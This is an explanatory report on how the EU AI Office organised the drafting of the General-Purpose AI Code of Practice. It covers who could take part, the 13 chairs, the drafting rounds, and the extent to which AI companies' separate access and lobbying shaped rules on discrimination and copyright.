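# How the EU AI Office designed the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

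## Why the Code was needed and whom the July 2024 call let in

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The Code accompanies the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Thirteen unpaid independent experts wrote the Code over about ten months while roughly a thousand participants commented on their drafts, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in it, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (EPRS, 2025).

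The drafting matters because the AI Act states the duties of model companies in very general terms, so whoever wrote the Code would decide, in practice, what a company could do to satisfy them. The European AI Office, the Commission unit that organised the drafting and oversees GPAI models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to model companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

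### What the Act required and what it left open

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company or body that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information to downstream providers (firms that build the model into their own AI systems), have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

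Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. These providers must assess and mitigate such risks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour), protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but the provider can try to rebut the presumption.

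To make these duties usable, Article 56 instructs the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. It set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force and three months before the GPAI duties began to apply. Under the article, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, industry, academia and other stakeholders may "support the process". The AI Office could later point to this difference in wording when it gave providers separate meetings.

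Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the law, but it isn't proof, and the Commission can still question it case by case. A harmonised standard, the technical kind that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would have the stronger effect of creating a legal presumption of conformity, but none existed for GPAI models when drafting began. Signing was voluntary, though providers were under a good deal of pressure to do it. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also count a signatory's commitments in the signatory's favour when setting a fine.

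The Code needed official endorsement to have any of this effect, but the Act does not make clear which kind. Under the Act, the AI Office and the AI Board (the body that represents the member states on the AI Act) assess a code's adequacy, meaning whether it covers the Act's obligations. The Commission can also approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that would give the code "general validity" throughout the Union. In guidelines of July 2025, after the Code was out, the Commission first stated clearly that a positive adequacy assessment is enough for signatories to rely on it. It remains unclear what general validity would add.

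If no code was ready by August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest*, the July 2024 document that opened the process, states in one passage that the Commission "may" provide such rules and in another that it "will". Either way, companies that disliked the idea of a code had a reason to help write it, since the Commission's rules might be stricter and they would have less say in them.

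### A late compromise with a precedent

No party's opening position in the AI Act negotiations included codes of practice for GPAI models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Council, which represents member state governments, wanted to extend the rules for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems once the Commission had adopted a further act. The European Parliament preferred general principles plus specific duties for what it called foundation models.

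In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Codes of practice entered the text soon afterwards, in the trilogue, the closed final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Those talks left no public record, but the timing and wording make it fairly safe to infer a link between the paper and Article 56.

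Kai Zenner worked on the negotiations as an adviser to a member of Parliament. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, he and Kutterer describe the codes as a "third way" between the governments' reluctance and Parliament's wish for a full legal framework. They credit Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, with suggesting the codes, and say he borrowed the idea from the 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of commitments by online platforms and others.

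The first version of the disinformation code, from 2018, left many auditors with the impression that companies were doing too little, too late. The Commission responded by pushing the companies harder, bringing in civil society and insisting on an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer say the AI Office used this experience as its blueprint. But the AI Office went much further. It had outside experts draft the text, with no obligation to reach consensus, whereas the signatories of the disinformation code had kept control of theirs.

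### The plan before the open call

Early reports suggested a narrower process. On 2 July 2024, the news service MLex reported that external consultants would manage the drafting (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, 2024). A group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs), including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's drafters, wrote to object to the plan as they understood it. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they feared that the Commission would "initially involve only interested providers of GPAI models" and let them "define concrete practices on their own terms". The MEPs asked for an inclusive process with civil society, academics and a wider range of companies.

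Breton replied that participation would be based on an open call, Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 11 July in *EU's AI Office to make open call for help*. Copyright holders could now apply too.

The order of events suggests that the letter changed the plan, but the evidence is thin. The claim that providers would come first rests on the MEPs' own description. MLex also understood on 11 July that the call might open as early as the following week, so the AI Office may already have been preparing it. The consultants stayed on in a nominally smaller role. The AI Office announced that contractors might help with "logistical and administrative tasks", in which it included consolidating participants' input. Euronews (2025) reported that the contract went to the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS.

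### The call of 30 July 2024

The AI Office opened the call two days before the Act entered into force. Applicants had until 18:00 on 25 August to fill in an online form and attach evidence that they qualified. This gave them less than four weeks, during the Brussels summer break. Successful applicants would be unpaid members of the Plenary, the full body of participants, which met online.

Every organisation had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that seek to influence its policies. The other requirements depended on the type of applicant.

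| Class of applicant | Link to the EU | What else the applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI model providers | Existing or planned operations, such as a model on the EU market or genuine steps towards offering one | That they met the Act's definition of a GPAI model provider |
| Downstream providers and other industry organisations | Existing or planned operations, such as an office, a partnership or a commercial agreement | A legitimate interest in the Code |
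| Civil society, rightsholder and other stakeholder organisations | An establishment or physical presence in the EU | A legitimate interest, and that they represented a group the Code would affect |
| Academics, independent experts and related expert organisations | None | Expertise in the topic of at least one working group |

Civil society organisations and rightsholders (authors, publishers, musicians and others who own copyright) faced the strictest tests. A company could qualify on its plans alone, but a campaign group had to be in the EU already and prove that it represented others. The AI Office reasoned that the Code would affect such organisations only if they were present in the Union. However, the class for experts also covered "related organisations with relevant expertise", so a research nonprofit from outside the EU could plausibly apply as an expert body, while a foreign consumer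 group or authors' union could not.

Three imaginary applicants show how the tests worked.

A researcher at a US university would have qualified most easily. Publications, a faculty post or a research project on a topic such as model evaluation would have been enough. The researcher needed no EU presence and, as an individual, no entry in the Transparency Register. The AI Office would admit the researcher in a personal capacity, not as a representative of the university. Academics could use the same form to volunteer as chairs, the experts who would lead the working groups and write the drafts.

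A novelist worried about AI companies training on published books would probably have been turned down, because one writer does not represent a wider group. The European AI Office encouraged rightsholders in that position to coordinate with an organisation that represented their interest. In practice, the novelist would have had to persuade an authors' association to raise the concern, and the association itself needed an EU presence, proof of its membership and an entry in the Register. A novelist who also published on copyright law might have qualified as an expert.

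A model company from outside the EU could qualify as a provider if it offered a model on the EU market, even without an office there. A company that had released a model only elsewhere could point to genuine steps towards entering the EU market, such as appointing a legal representative in the Union. Unlike the researcher and the novelist, recognized providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round and say at the end whether they expected to use the Code.

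### Four working groups, three rounds

Participants could join as many of the four working groups as they liked, provided they followed the meetings. The first group covered transparency and copyright. It was the only one that clearly suited rightsholders, who shared it with everyone interested in technical documentation. The other three groups worked on duties that apply only to providers of the most capable models. The second dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, the third with technical measures to reduce them, and the fourth with risk management and governance inside companies.

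The groups' work largely excluded the public summary of training content, a subject of concern to rightsholders, although Article 56 lists it among the matters a code should cover. The AI Office, rather than the chairs, wrote the template for the summary, and participants could comment on its preliminary ideas.

Under the plan, the chairs would prepare a first draft of the Code from the answers to a public consultation. The working groups would then meet three times to discuss successive drafts, and participants could comment in the meetings or in writing within two weeks. A closing plenary would present the finished Code in April 2025. By 6 September the AI Office was referring to four drafting rounds, possibly because it now counted the preparation of the first draft as one.

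### The consultation and the kick-off

The consultation opened on the same day as the call. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited model providers, other businesses, civil society, rightsholders and academics to send views and findings. The questions covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk, and how to review and monitor the Code. Anyone with an interest could answer, so the novelist without an association could still send views to the chairs before the first draft, but could not take part in the later rounds.

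The original deadline was 10 September. Ten trade associations, including DOT Europe and CCIA, complained that six weeks over the summer recess was too short and asked for at least two more weeks (Euronews, 2024). The AI Office extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September, which The Decoder, a technology news site, attributed to industry protests. The consultation drew 427 submissions.

The AI Office held the online kick-off plenary on 30 September, twelve days after the consultation closed, and presented initial results. That left very little time to analyse 427 sets of answers, and the chairs' first draft was due within weeks.

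### What "a thousand" counts

Official accounts of the Code nearly always mention a thousand participants. The number has referred to several different things.

The figure of about 1,000 referred first to applicants and later to participants. The European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024), dated 6 September, reported that "almost 1000 organisations and individuals" had expressed interest, and that the AI Office was still checking whether they qualified. At the end of that month, the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reported "nearly 1,000 attendees", all of them eligible. In March 2025, the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page identified the nearly 1,000 participants at the kick-off as "the eligible respondents to the call", but also put the number of participants in the drafting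 at more than 1,000.

When the Code came out, the AI Office raised the figure to over 1,400 stakeholders in a thank-you message to participants, which CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces. It gave no breakdown. The total may combine the thousand participants with the 427 consultation submissions, but this is a guess, and some organisations surely did both. At a press briefing, a European Commission spokesperson said that more than 1,000 stakeholders had "drafted" the Code. In fact, 13 people wrote the drafts and the stakeholders commented on them.

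It seems that about a thousand organisations and individuals applied, and that roughly as many were admitted. That figure counts each organisation once, however many people or companies it represents. Each organisation had to reply through a single point of contact. According to the feedback form on the first draft, which ACT | The App Association (2024) filled in, the organisers would discard a response from anyone else. A trade association with hundreds of member companies could therefore send only one reply, as could a lone academic.

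If nearly a thousand applied and nearly a thousand qualified, the AI Office cannot have turned away a large share, though these figures are rounded and it could have refused dozens. It has not publicly announced whether it rejected anyone, and no applicant is known to have gone to court over a refusal. The Commission holds a full list of participants, as well as a presentation on the applications and selection that it showed to the Plenary. In December 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho requested these documents through AsktheEU, a website for public requests to EU institutions. The Commission proposed in February 2026 that Carvalho narrow the request to 15 documents, and later sent several batches of files.

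## How 13 chairs turned a thousand participants' comments into a text

The chairs, a group of 13 academics and independent experts (five chairs and eight vice-chairs), wrote the Code. They had volunteered through the same call as the participants. The participants whom the AI Office admitted did not write any of the Code or vote on it.

### Who held the pen

The European AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, their ability to do the job and their independence. Candidates had to know the subject of at least one working group and show experience of similar work, such as running large discussions or condensing comments from many parties. They could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the Code. The AI Office said it "might" publish these declarations. It did not pay the chairs, although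 the job would take time every week and much more during intensive drafting periods. This probably favoured people supported by a university or nonprofit.

The Commission announced the chairs' names on 30 September 2024, the day of the kick-off. Its notice, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces, added geographical diversity and gender balance to the selection criteria.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
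|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency | Nuria Oliver, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Rishi Bommasani, Stanford |
| 1, copyright | Alexander Peukert, Goethe University Frankfurt | Céline Castets-Renard, University of Ottawa |
| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent |
| 3, technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, Cambridge |
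| 4, governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Markus Anderljung, Center for a New American Security; Anka Reuel, Stanford |

Ten of the 13 chairs were EU citizens, but eight had their main affiliation outside the EU. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only the two responsible for copyright were lawyers.

Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance whose member organisations represent about 140,000 authors and performers, objected in its *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025) that several chairs came from US research institutions with close links to AI providers. It thought this contradicted the Code's European mandate and put European rightsholders at a disadvantage.

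Zenner and Kutterer had made the opposite case before the appointments. They also wanted strong EU representation, but pointed out that many leading AI safety experts work outside the EU and that the Act itself requires attention to international approaches. They argued that well-known international chairs would give the Code more legitimacy and make it easier for foreign companies to go along with it.

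The weaker part of the German objection seems to be the one about where the chairs worked. A professor in Frankfurt and a French professor in Ottawa were responsible for the copyright rules, which mattered most to authors. Links to AI companies would be more serious, but the alliance named no chair or company. The official biographies mention one earlier job at a major model developer, Zacherl's at DeepMind. They don't cover research funding, so they can't rule out other links. The declarations of interest would be the obvious place to look for those.

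The AI Office had planned for one chair to coordinate the whole text and keep the groups' drafts consistent, but it never appointed one. It had all the chairs sign a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the Office's written approval. Outsiders therefore know much more about when the drafts appeared and how many comments came in than about why the chairs accepted or rejected particular comments.

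### One round, from draft to draft

The chairs based their first draft on the answers to the summer consultation and a workshop with model providers. The Commission published the draft on 14 November 2024. The working groups met online the following week, one a day from 18 to 21 November, and the Plenary met on the 22nd, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). In the group meetings, participants commented and asked questions, and the chairs polled them. The Plenary then heard a summary of all the discussions.

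Participants also sent 354 written submissions through an online platform. The chairs heard from model providers in dedicated workshops. Between 27 November and 11 December, they presented their work to national experts, the AI Board and a working group of the European Parliament. The second draft came out on 19 December, five weeks after the first (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024).

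The same cycle followed the second and third drafts.

| Version | Published | Form | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages | 354 submissions |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages | 336 submissions, due 15 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents | Due 30 March |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters | None invited |

The second draft of the Code was nearly twice as long as the first and introduced key performance indicators, which measure how well a company keeps its commitments. The third draft dropped the indicators.

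It is hard to tell how much of this the comments caused. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that feedback had led to "substantial changes", but Initiative Urheberrecht thought the chairs had barely considered the written comments of civil society and smaller organisations. Both could be true, since the chairs could change the text a great deal while following some participants far more than others. They didn't need consensus, and they adopted rules that many participants rejected. In late March 2025, a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders wrote in STM's *Joint statement on the third draft* that "we cannot support it". The confidentiality declaration prevents the chairs from going through the comments in public to show how they used them.

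### Why four groups produced three chapters

The AI Office's four groups didn't match the way the Act divides the duties. Transparency and copyright shared a group, although they have different aims and the open-source exemption covers only transparency. The other three groups all worked on systemic risk, which the Act covers in a single article.

With each draft, the chairs brought the code's structure closer to the Act's. The first draft already had separate measures for transparency and copyright, and the second merged the systemic-risk material into one section. By January 2025, transparency and copyright had separate meetings. The third draft had one shared document with a preamble and 18 commitments, and one document each for transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

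By then the parts read like the work of separate teams. The transparency section included a form for companies to fill in. Two law professors had written the copyright section in dense legal language. The safety section ran to 61 pages, with drawings, a glossary and recommendations to the AI Office. The lack of a coordinator surely contributed to these differences, though even a coordinator would have had to deal with groups whose topics didn't follow the Act's own divisions.

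The final Code came out as three separately written chapters with no shared document, so a company could now sign one chapter without the others. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and the Commission accepted that. Some civil society groups have since embraced the split. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights organisation WITNESS, backs calls to update the three parts separately, "almost as three separate codes".

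### What an ordinary participant could do

According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, working group members could give input in four ways: answering polls during the online meetings, applying to speak, submitting questions through an online form, and filling in a survey on the draft. Each meeting had room for about ten speakers, whom the organisers selected in advance.

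According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, questions went through Slido, a web tool for submitting and voting on questions, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. The investigation's sources added that the organisers sometimes side-stepped controversial questions. Participants could not unmute themselves and had no chat, but they could react with emojis while someone else was speaking.

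The survey was the only channel that gave everyone room for a detailed argument, but its timing could be awkward. Participants received the second draft on 19 December, and written comments were due on 15 January, two days before the working-group meeting on copyright. An authors' association that had joined to discuss copyright, for example, could not use the survey to raise anything it learned at that meeting. The timetable for the third draft was more sensible, with meetings in the week of 17 March and written comments due on 30 March.

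*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson who rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that everyone had an equal chance to contribute and used the same channels. This accurately describes the formal rules, except for the separate workshops for model providers. But answering a survey on a 66-page draft is much harder for a small association than for a company with a policy department.

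### Numbers, deadline and meeting rules

Critics complained about the size of the process, its speed and how the AI Office ran the meetings. These problems had different causes, and the AI Office could have avoided some more easily than others.

Speaking time was short mostly because the working groups were so large. MediaLaws puts each group at about 300 members, and Initiative Urheberrecht gives an average attendance of 255. If all 255 had spoken for two minutes each, a meeting would have lasted eight and a half hours. With ten speakers, about 4% of attendees got a turn. The AI Office could have split the groups, but then the unpaid chairs would have had to attend many more meetings.

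The number of participants is a much weaker explanation for the missing chat. A chat among 255 people would have been messy and needed a moderator, but it would have taken no meeting time. It would also have let participants find allies, which was harder still because the AI Office did not give them a full list of the individuals taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for one and didn't get it. She told Corporate Europe Observatory that she wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked the people up afterwards.

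The lack of a public participant list mattered more because popular questions on Slido got answers, which gave an advantage to groups that could coordinate their votes. By Initiative Urheberrecht's estimate, about a third of participants took part as individual experts. These experts had to show the AI Office evidence of their expertise, which other participants couldn't see, but they didn't have to disclose their institutional or financial ties. The AI Office could have published a list despite the Plenary's size and the deadline. Privacy may have been a concern, but the AI Office had warned applicants in the call that it might make their names public.

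All sides complained about the speed. *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on the tech trade association CCIA's blog, Disruptive Competition Project, objected that participants had only ten days to comment on the first draft and would have to study the second over the holidays. The call had promised two weeks for written comments, so the post may have been counting working days. It also doubted that the chairs could take account of hundreds of responses before the next draft, due in mid-December.

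Civil society organisations had the same problem and fewer people to deal with it. Corporate Europe Observatory found that many relied on one or two staff members to follow the entire process. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the draft to be discussed. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice. The European Writers' Council called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. The two camps disagreed about who was most disadvantaged. According to the industry post, it was model developers, since they made up only 4% of participants.

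The Act's deadline explains much of the haste. Applications and the consultation took two of the nine months before the kick-off, which left seven for three drafts and a final text. But with a few days' change to the schedule, the AI Office could have closed applications for speaking slots after sending out a draft, collected written comments after the copyright meeting, and still met the deadline.

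Participants didn't get another draft either, despite the extra time. Written comments closed on 30 March, and the final Code appeared more than three months later. Just before the closing workshops of 2 and 3 July, CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reported that the final text would contain copyright provisions that had not circulated during drafting. The chairs had planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry after the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants at the civil society workshop heard that only minor changes were still possible.

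Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, withdrew from the drafting on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that it saw no safeguards in the Code for the right to information and complained of the tech industry's "overwhelming influence" on the drafting. "We have not been heard," said its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, according to Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025). Bruttin said the third draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information.

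A longer timetable might not have kept the organisation in, since it objected to what the chairs had done with its input. It left three days after the last written deadline, so it gave up fairly little. Other groups stayed because they feared a weaker Code without them. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying also had a drawback, because it let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result.

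### The AI Office's own hand, and the member states'

The final Code missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. The chairs had warned in the third draft that they would need more time for deliberation, "both externally and internally". Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* described a text facing criticism and an intense lobbying campaign by large tech companies.

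Peukert, the copyright co-chair, instead attributes the delay primarily to coordination between the chairs, the AI Office and other Commission departments, including the one for copyright. His explanation appears in *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, a Goethe University Frankfurt article on his part in the Code. It deserves considerable weight because he took part in the coordination and the journalists didn't, though as a copyright chair he may have seen more of the copyright department than the other chairs did. The two explanations are also compatible, since officials facing heavy lobbying have good reason to go over a text again.

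The same article states that the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". The chairs coordinated every draft with the Commission's hierarchy before publication, and sometimes received detailed comments. Since the Commission ran the process and also had to endorse the result, the chairs could hardly ignore its views. The Commission's announcement of 10 July, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), suggests more independence than this account does. It says that the Commission "received" the Code, a tool "developed by 13 independent experts". The chairs did write the Code, and the Commission did not always like what they wrote.

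Some of this influence was visible from the start. The AI Office wrote the consultation questions, gave the chairs legal advice and was to supply the proposal from which the second working group would develop its list of systemic risks. In the second draft, it inserted an information box into the experts' text, noting that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggesting that the chairs' thoughts on the concept might belong in AI Office guidelines instead. The AI Office and the chairs evidently had not settled which matters belonged in the Code and which in the Commission's guidance.

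Because the AI Office wrote the training-content template itself, rightsholders had one chance to comment on it in writing, until 31 January 2025, instead of several. The advantage for them is that every provider has to use the template, whereas the Code binds only those that sign it.

Member states were much less involved in writing the text, even though three of their governments had pushed for codes. The AI Board's steering group on GPAI first met on 27 November 2024, after the first draft had come out. From then on the chairs briefed national representatives in each round, and the Board mostly advised or watched. The national authorities that Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite had no influence, probably because none was operational in time. The European Parliament, which Article 56 doesn't mention, met the chairs in every round.

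## What access AI companies had and whether it changed the Code

AI companies also met the chairs in every round, in workshops that other participants could not attend. The AI Office had promised in its July 2024 call to share minutes of these workshops with the whole Plenary. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that participants never received them.

The two groups' April 2025 investigation is the most detailed account of what the companies wanted. The campaigners interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and read lobby papers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and the employers' federation BusinessEurope. The papers show what companies asked for, but the account of how the process worked relies only on interviews. Most of the people quoted by name come from civil society or authors' organisations. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice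 procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed on the day the investigation came out, but it isn't independent confirmation because the council's secretary general was one of the investigation's sources.

The reported list of workshop invitees included fifteen US companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up nearly half the list, so it must have had a little over 30 names. The French developer Mistral was also on it. The other 350 or so organisations in the process had no access to these workshops. Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one after the third draft.

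Google, however, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, but the participants never voted and the chairs could overrule a majority. Being outnumbered therefore did the companies little harm, and speaking directly with the chairs helped them a lot.

When the Commission's spokesperson rejected the charge of favouritism, he did not address the missing minutes, at least in the remarks that Kroet reports.

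### The case for separate meetings

The legal argument for the workshops rests on Article 56(3), which distinguishes between providers, who "participate" in the process, and others, who "support" it. Padova and Thess (2024), in *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the tech trade association CCIA, read this as giving providers a stronger position. They argued that the AI Office should offer providers more opportunities for input and give that input more weight, because providers would have to comply with the Code and understood the technology, whereas the AI Office was new and still hiring.

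Peukert, the copyright co-chair, has since defended the workshops on similar grounds. He argues that only providers have duties under this part of the Act, that only they can sign the Code, and that they know best how their models work and where the limits are. He also points out that the chairs were free to meet any other stakeholder who asked.

These are good reasons to consult companies closely on questions such as what a model evaluation can detect. They are weaker reasons when the dispute is about which risks the Act covers or how far a company should go to avoid training on pirated books. Companies know what checking for pirated books would cost them, but authors know more about the harm done when nobody checks. Article 56(3) also contains no reason for preventing other participants from reading the minutes.

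Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, but the Office included it while giving providers direct access.

### One chair's meetings

People could also meet a chair outside the workshops. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries for his meetings as co-chair from November 2024 to June 2025, excluding the plenaries and workshops that the Commission hosted.

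| Type | Entries | Who |
|---|---|---|
| AI and technology companies | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face, Alibaba |
| Conference talks and lectures | 6 | Various hosts, including Initiative Urheberrecht |
| Rightsholders and media | 5 | German news agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, music publishers, scientific publishers |
| Academics | 4 | European Copyright Society (twice), other researchers (twice) |
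| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Italy, Finland |
| Technology associations | 2 | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| Civil society and think tanks | 2 | Open Future, Lisbon Council |
| Organisation not identified | 2 | |

Excluding talks, Peukert had 28 meetings, about a third of them with AI companies. If both unidentified organisations were AI companies, the share would be closer to 40%.

The balance shifted between the second and third drafts, when AI companies had six of his 12 meetings. The rightsholders he met in those weeks were Getty Images and dpa, and no organisation of authors or musicians appears in the log. The copyright text also moved furthest towards the companies' position in this period.

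Both sides were able to discuss the third draft in meetings after written comments had closed. Peukert met OpenAI on 15 April, two weeks after the deadline, dpa on 17 April, and the scientific publishers in May.

Peukert's log is limited evidence about the 13 chairs as a group. He worked on copyright, where rightsholders had the most reason to ask for a meeting, so the chairs who dealt with safety may have met a very different mix of groups. The log also doesn't show who requested each meeting or what Peukert did afterwards. If he met everyone who asked, part of the imbalance comes from who asked, and a company with lobbyists in Brussels is more likely to ask than an association with two employees.

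Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. They give no source for the claim about access. Peukert's log lists discussions of the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments on 25 and 27 June, but none with a company. Any access the companies had was therefore probably not exclusive, but they may still have received the text from the Commission, whose own contacts are not in the log.

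### Two rules, draft by draft

There is good evidence that companies asked for weaker wording in the rules on discrimination and third-party datasets, and that they got it. It is much harder to establish that the chairs weakened the wording because the companies asked, since neither a meeting with a company nor a change it wanted proves influence.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
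|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | Optional, "for potential consideration" | Not one of four named risks, but providers must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No such measure |
| Public information on copyright policy | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
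| Opt-out signals other than the main web standard | Best efforts | Best efforts | Firm commitment to signals that meet certain conditions |

Fortune (2025) reported that the first two drafts treated discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft also introduced a category of additional risks that providers could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft then used identical wording to argue, in papers they sent to member states, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in this optional category. The chairs moved it to that category in the third draft.

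The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or that both copied from the same document. It can't show that the chairs followed them. The papers went to governments, and it isn't known whether the same sentence reached the chairs through the workshops or the written comments.

The chairs could also have had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the third draft used this test for its optional risks. Much simpler models can also discriminate, so even without prompting from Google, a careful drafter might have doubted that discrimination qualified. But the definition also expressly mentions effects on fundamental rights, and the chairs had read it differently in two earlier drafts. The companies' request probably contributed, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

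The final Code partly reversed this concession. It names four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but providers must also look for other systemic risks and, in doing so, consider fundamental rights, among other things.

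The dispute over datasets was about what a company should check when it trains a model on material someone else collected. The first two drafts called for "copyright due diligence". Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper on the second draft in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended that due diligence be subject to "reasonable efforts", a phrase the third draft used.

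This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because "reasonable efforts" is a stock phrase that any lawyer might use to soften a duty. The chairs also went further than the paper had asked, leaving the final Code with no measure on third-party datasets.

COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* reports that at the last plenary session the chair spoke of possibly making this deletion because all categories of stakeholders had criticised the checks. COMMUNIA, a digital-rights group, disagreed with both companies and rightsholders, so it had little reason to invent an excuse for the chairs.

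Still, criticism from all sides doesn't explain why the chairs deleted the measure. Companies thought the checks were too burdensome, while authors' groups had wanted stronger duties and had joined other rightsholders in refusing to support the third draft. The chairs could have answered the authors by restoring due diligence. Instead, whatever their motive, they gave companies more or less what they wanted and gave authors nothing.

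Other changes went against the companies. Rightsholders can opt out of having their work used for training, usually through the Robot Exclusion Protocol, a web standard for telling crawlers which pages to leave alone. The protocol works badly for music and film, which often appear on platforms that the rightsholders don't control. For three drafts, the chair insisted that the Code could require only best efforts for other opt-out signals. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders kept objecting, and the final Code commits signatories to respect other signals if a standards body has adopted them or they are widely used and generally agreed.

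Other changes suited opposing camps. The first draft contained measures against copyright infringement in products built on a model. Model providers disliked them, and civil society groups feared the measures would force companies to filter what users could generate. The chairs dropped them in the second draft, which would have looked like a win for lobbying to anyone who had seen only the providers' comments.

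### The threat not to sign

Companies had power even without meetings, because signing the Code was voluntary and the Commission would have been embarrassed if the large developers had refused. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign, though Corporate Europe Observatory reports that it would refuse only if there were no significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation.

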